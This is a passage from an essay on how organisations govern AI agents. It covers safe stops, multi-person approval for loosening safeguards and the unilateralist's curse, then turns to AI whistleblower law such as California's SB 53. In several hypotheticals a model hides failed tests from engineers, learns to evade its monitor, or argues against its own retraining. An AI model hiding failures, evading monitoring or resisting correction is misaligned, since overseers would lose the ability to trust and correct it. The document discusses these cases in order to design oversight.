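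These figures don't include the time it takes to reach the panel, which could matter a lot if the agent were deleting records. A better solution is to build a safe stop, where the agent finishes the record it is moving, saves its place and then waits. The company could let anyone trigger this stop and reserve the immediate cut-off for two people. It needs to build and test the safe stop before the agent starts work, and the agent shouldn't be able to disable it.

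Restarting the agent gives it more freedom, so it counts as loosening a safeguard and should need several people's agreement. If one person could restart it alone, the most pessimistic and most optimistic employees could repeatedly reverse each other's decisions.

### A factory where any worker can stop the line

Workers in Toyota's car plants have a version of this power. A worker who notices a problem pulls the andon cord to summon a team leader. If they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that section, the line stops. Kazuhiro Mishina reported in an early-1990s Harvard Business School case study of the plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, that a typical worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line.

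Workers therefore used the cord freely, and most pulls caused little disruption. The pulls that didn't lead to a stop weren't necessarily mistakes, because the leader may have fixed a real fault in time. The figures also don't show how many of the actual stops were unnecessary, so a company can't use them to estimate how often its own staff would stop an agent wrongly.

The design is still worth copying. A worker only has to be sure that somebody should look, not that the whole line should stop. Any of the forty could likewise call the engineer on duty, and the agent would pause automatically if nobody answered within five minutes. This would also help people who hesitate because they fear responsibility for a bad outcome, as many participants in Lewis and colleagues' experiments did.

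A company could review each stop afterwards and record whether it was needed, but it shouldn't be alarmed if most were not. If a mistaken stop costs $2,000 and a missed one costs $500,000, stopping makes sense whenever the chance of serious trouble is above about one in 250. At that threshold, about 249 of every 250 stops would be unneeded, and reprimanding people for them would soon discourage staff from stopping the agent at all.

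### When people dispute the direction of a change

Some changes don't clearly tighten or loosen a safeguard. Suppose a model has started to hide failed tests from the engineers, and one engineer wants to retrain it to stop. Her colleague fears that retraining will only teach the model to hide failures in ways the monitor can't detect. They disagree about whether the change will give the overseers more control or less.

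If the company lets one person tighten a safeguard but requires several to loosen it, whoever labels a change as tightening or loosening also decides which rule applies, so the proposer shouldn't choose the label. The safer default is to treat a disputed change as a loosening and send it to the panel. Keeping a copy of the old model makes it easier to reverse a mistaken change, but not to undo what the new model does in the meantime.

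While the panel decides on the change, either engineer could take the faulty model out of service alone, as long as doing so is safe and causes little disruption. The power to stop a model is different from the power to stop people from correcting it, even if both sound cautious.

The difference matters most when the model can argue against its own correction. It might tell an engineer, perhaps truthfully, that retraining would erase a useful habit of warning users about dangerous requests. If any of the forty can block the retraining, the model needs to convince only one of them, just as it would to get its monitoring switched off. Requiring two of three named people to approve a block makes this much harder.

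A company that wants to let individuals delay a correction could make the delay expire after a day and keep the model out of service until then. An engineer with doubts would have time for a second look, but the model couldn't keep running uncorrected by convincing one person.

### The case for mavericks

All these rules restrain people who disagree with their colleagues, as some of history's most admired people did. The essay *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone does far more good than harm in most areas. It cites Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false.

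According to the essay, people already face many pressures not to act alone. They tend to conform and to be loyal to their friends, and dissenters may lose money or promotion, or even go to prison. Working out a better way of doing things is also hard, and a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, the essay says people mostly understand the dangers already and well-meaning individuals are a minor part of the problem. Anyone who wants to prevent an action should therefore point to the specific harm it would do.

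Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear that following their principle would have made history go better, because mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do harm. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among everyone with access, he would probably have kept the papers secret.

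In an even more awkward case from the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues say the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. They call this embarrassing for their argument. They add in a footnote that Galileo may not have been in a unilateralist situation, since it is unclear whether many others could have done what he did or whether everyone involved cared only about the common good. Galileo does not appear in the 2016 paper.

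### How strong the objection is

One reply is that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the successes may have been rarer than the failures but more spectacular. This is a plausible reason the historical impression could be wrong, but nobody has a complete list of people who acted alone to confirm that it is.

They also question who should have a vote. If Ellsberg had counted the American public and others affected by the war, he might have found a majority for publishing, but those people didn't know what the papers said. The 2013 version suggests that someone in this position could imagine what outsiders would choose if they had the information. That helps, but the person who wants to publish still has to guess the opinions of millions of people, and he may guess that they agree with him.

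The most relevant reply for a company is that its staff may already be too reluctant to act alone. If so, the curse may push them closer to the right level of initiative, and removing only the curse could make things worse. The 2013 version compares this to putting a new boot on one foot and keeping an old moccasin on the other. Bostrom and colleagues think the pressure to conform may be weaker now than in Galileo's time, because scientists win prizes for originality. They also consider whether past mavericks were just lucky, in which case the mavericks' success gives no reason to reject the principle today.

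Several of the essay's examples also don't fit the model. Slave owners and Nazis weren't weighing the common good and reaching a different estimate. A reader of the essay made a similar point about the Pentagon Papers, since many of the people who kept the papers secret had taken part in the actions described in them. Hospitals could try handwashing and give it up if it failed, so a mistake would have done little harm. Petrov's judgement helped to prevent an irreversible act, so his case better supports letting one person stop something dangerous than letting one person start it.

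When a repair is late and customers are waiting, an engineer probably faces more pressure to switch off an agent's monitoring than to leave it on. Hardly anybody urges him to leave it on. If xAI's account is right, the first change to Grok's instructions in 2025 shows that one well-meaning employee can cause a problem alone. The essay's argument therefore does little to justify letting one person loosen a safeguard. It is a much stronger argument for letting one person report that a safeguard has failed, because that person may well face pressure to keep quiet.

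Another reader of the essay proposed the motto "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". If 90 per cent of a population repeat one guru's view, their agreement is little more evidence than the guru's opinion alone, as with approvers who share errors. A company that discourages its staff from arguing against the majority would make its panel less reliable in the same way.

### Speaking out about safety

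An employee who reports that an agent ran unmonitored gives the agent no new freedom and helps more people oversee it, so the report isn't a loosening as defined here. Publishing the model's weights, or instructions for getting around its monitor, would be a loosening, even if the employee did it to expose a danger. A company can therefore let anyone report a problem alone while requiring agreement before anybody releases material that makes the system harder to control.

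Disclosure can still do harm. Nobody can take back information once it is public, and an employee may be wrong about the danger or reveal customers' secrets. The curse can apply here too, since many employees may know the same facts and any of them can go to a journalist. Reporting to a board or a regulator carries less of this risk, because the recipient can check the claim before it spreads further. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* also points out that a higher threshold for publishing reduces harmful publication but makes people more likely to stay silent when they should publish.

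Fear can make it very likely that nobody reports a danger that should be reported. Suppose five people know about a danger, and reporting it has a V* of +1. If they follow their own judgement, at least one of them will almost certainly report it. If fear of losing their jobs makes each of them behave as though the value were three standard deviations lower, the chance that anyone reports it falls to 11 per cent. Protection that removed a third of that reduction would raise the chance to 58 per cent.

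Fear also changes what an employee can learn from colleagues who say nothing. If the other four could have reported the danger safely, their silence suggests that they thought it wasn't serious. But the employee can infer very little about the danger from their silence if they might have lost their jobs for reporting it. An employee who is unsure could ask them privately what they think, which is safer than inferring it from their actions.

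In their 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues also worry that conformity helps groups that are already powerful to act together, including groups that do harm. They imagine mafia bosses whose cartel survives because each defers to the others. Society would be better off if any one of them could break it up by leaving. A company that asked its staff to settle safety complaints by majority vote could protect its managers in a similar way.

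### What the law protects

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how much people can lose by speaking out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them much, because those laws protect reports of illegal acts and many of the risks they feared weren't illegal.

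California went further with a law, SB 53, that took effect in January 2026. The law, as published on FindLaw, forbids developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

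The protection has large gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the provision on catastrophic risks covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it is unclear how many people that includes. A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the public, even when the danger is imminent. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per act of retaliation, though the employee can also sue for damages.

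The law does not cover contractors either, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to the bill. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

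Employees outside the safety team do have some protection. LawAI notes that any employee may report a suspected violation of SB 53 itself to a government agency. Such violations include a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework and misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Under the definitions in Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107*, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers must report such incidents to the state, so an employee who reasonably believes the company has hidden one can report that.

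These rules would probably do little for the forty engineers if their company only uses an agent that somebody else developed. SB 53 applies to companies that train models with a very large amount of computing power, and in January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples. California's general law would still protect an engineer who reported a suspected crime or other violation, though not one who reported a dangerous but legal decision to switch off the monitoring.

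A bipartisan Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), could fill some of these gaps. It would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger, even if the danger itself broke no law. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. Connecticut has passed its own law on internal reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United States*.

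Without waiting for Congress, a company can promise in its contracts not to punish anyone, including contractors, for reporting a safety concern in good faith to its board or a regulator. It can also leave out the kind of agreement that Kokotajlo refused to sign. An engineer who finds that a colleague has left the agent unmonitored could then stop the agent or report what happened without anyone's permission, but would still need the panel's agreement to let it run unmonitored again.
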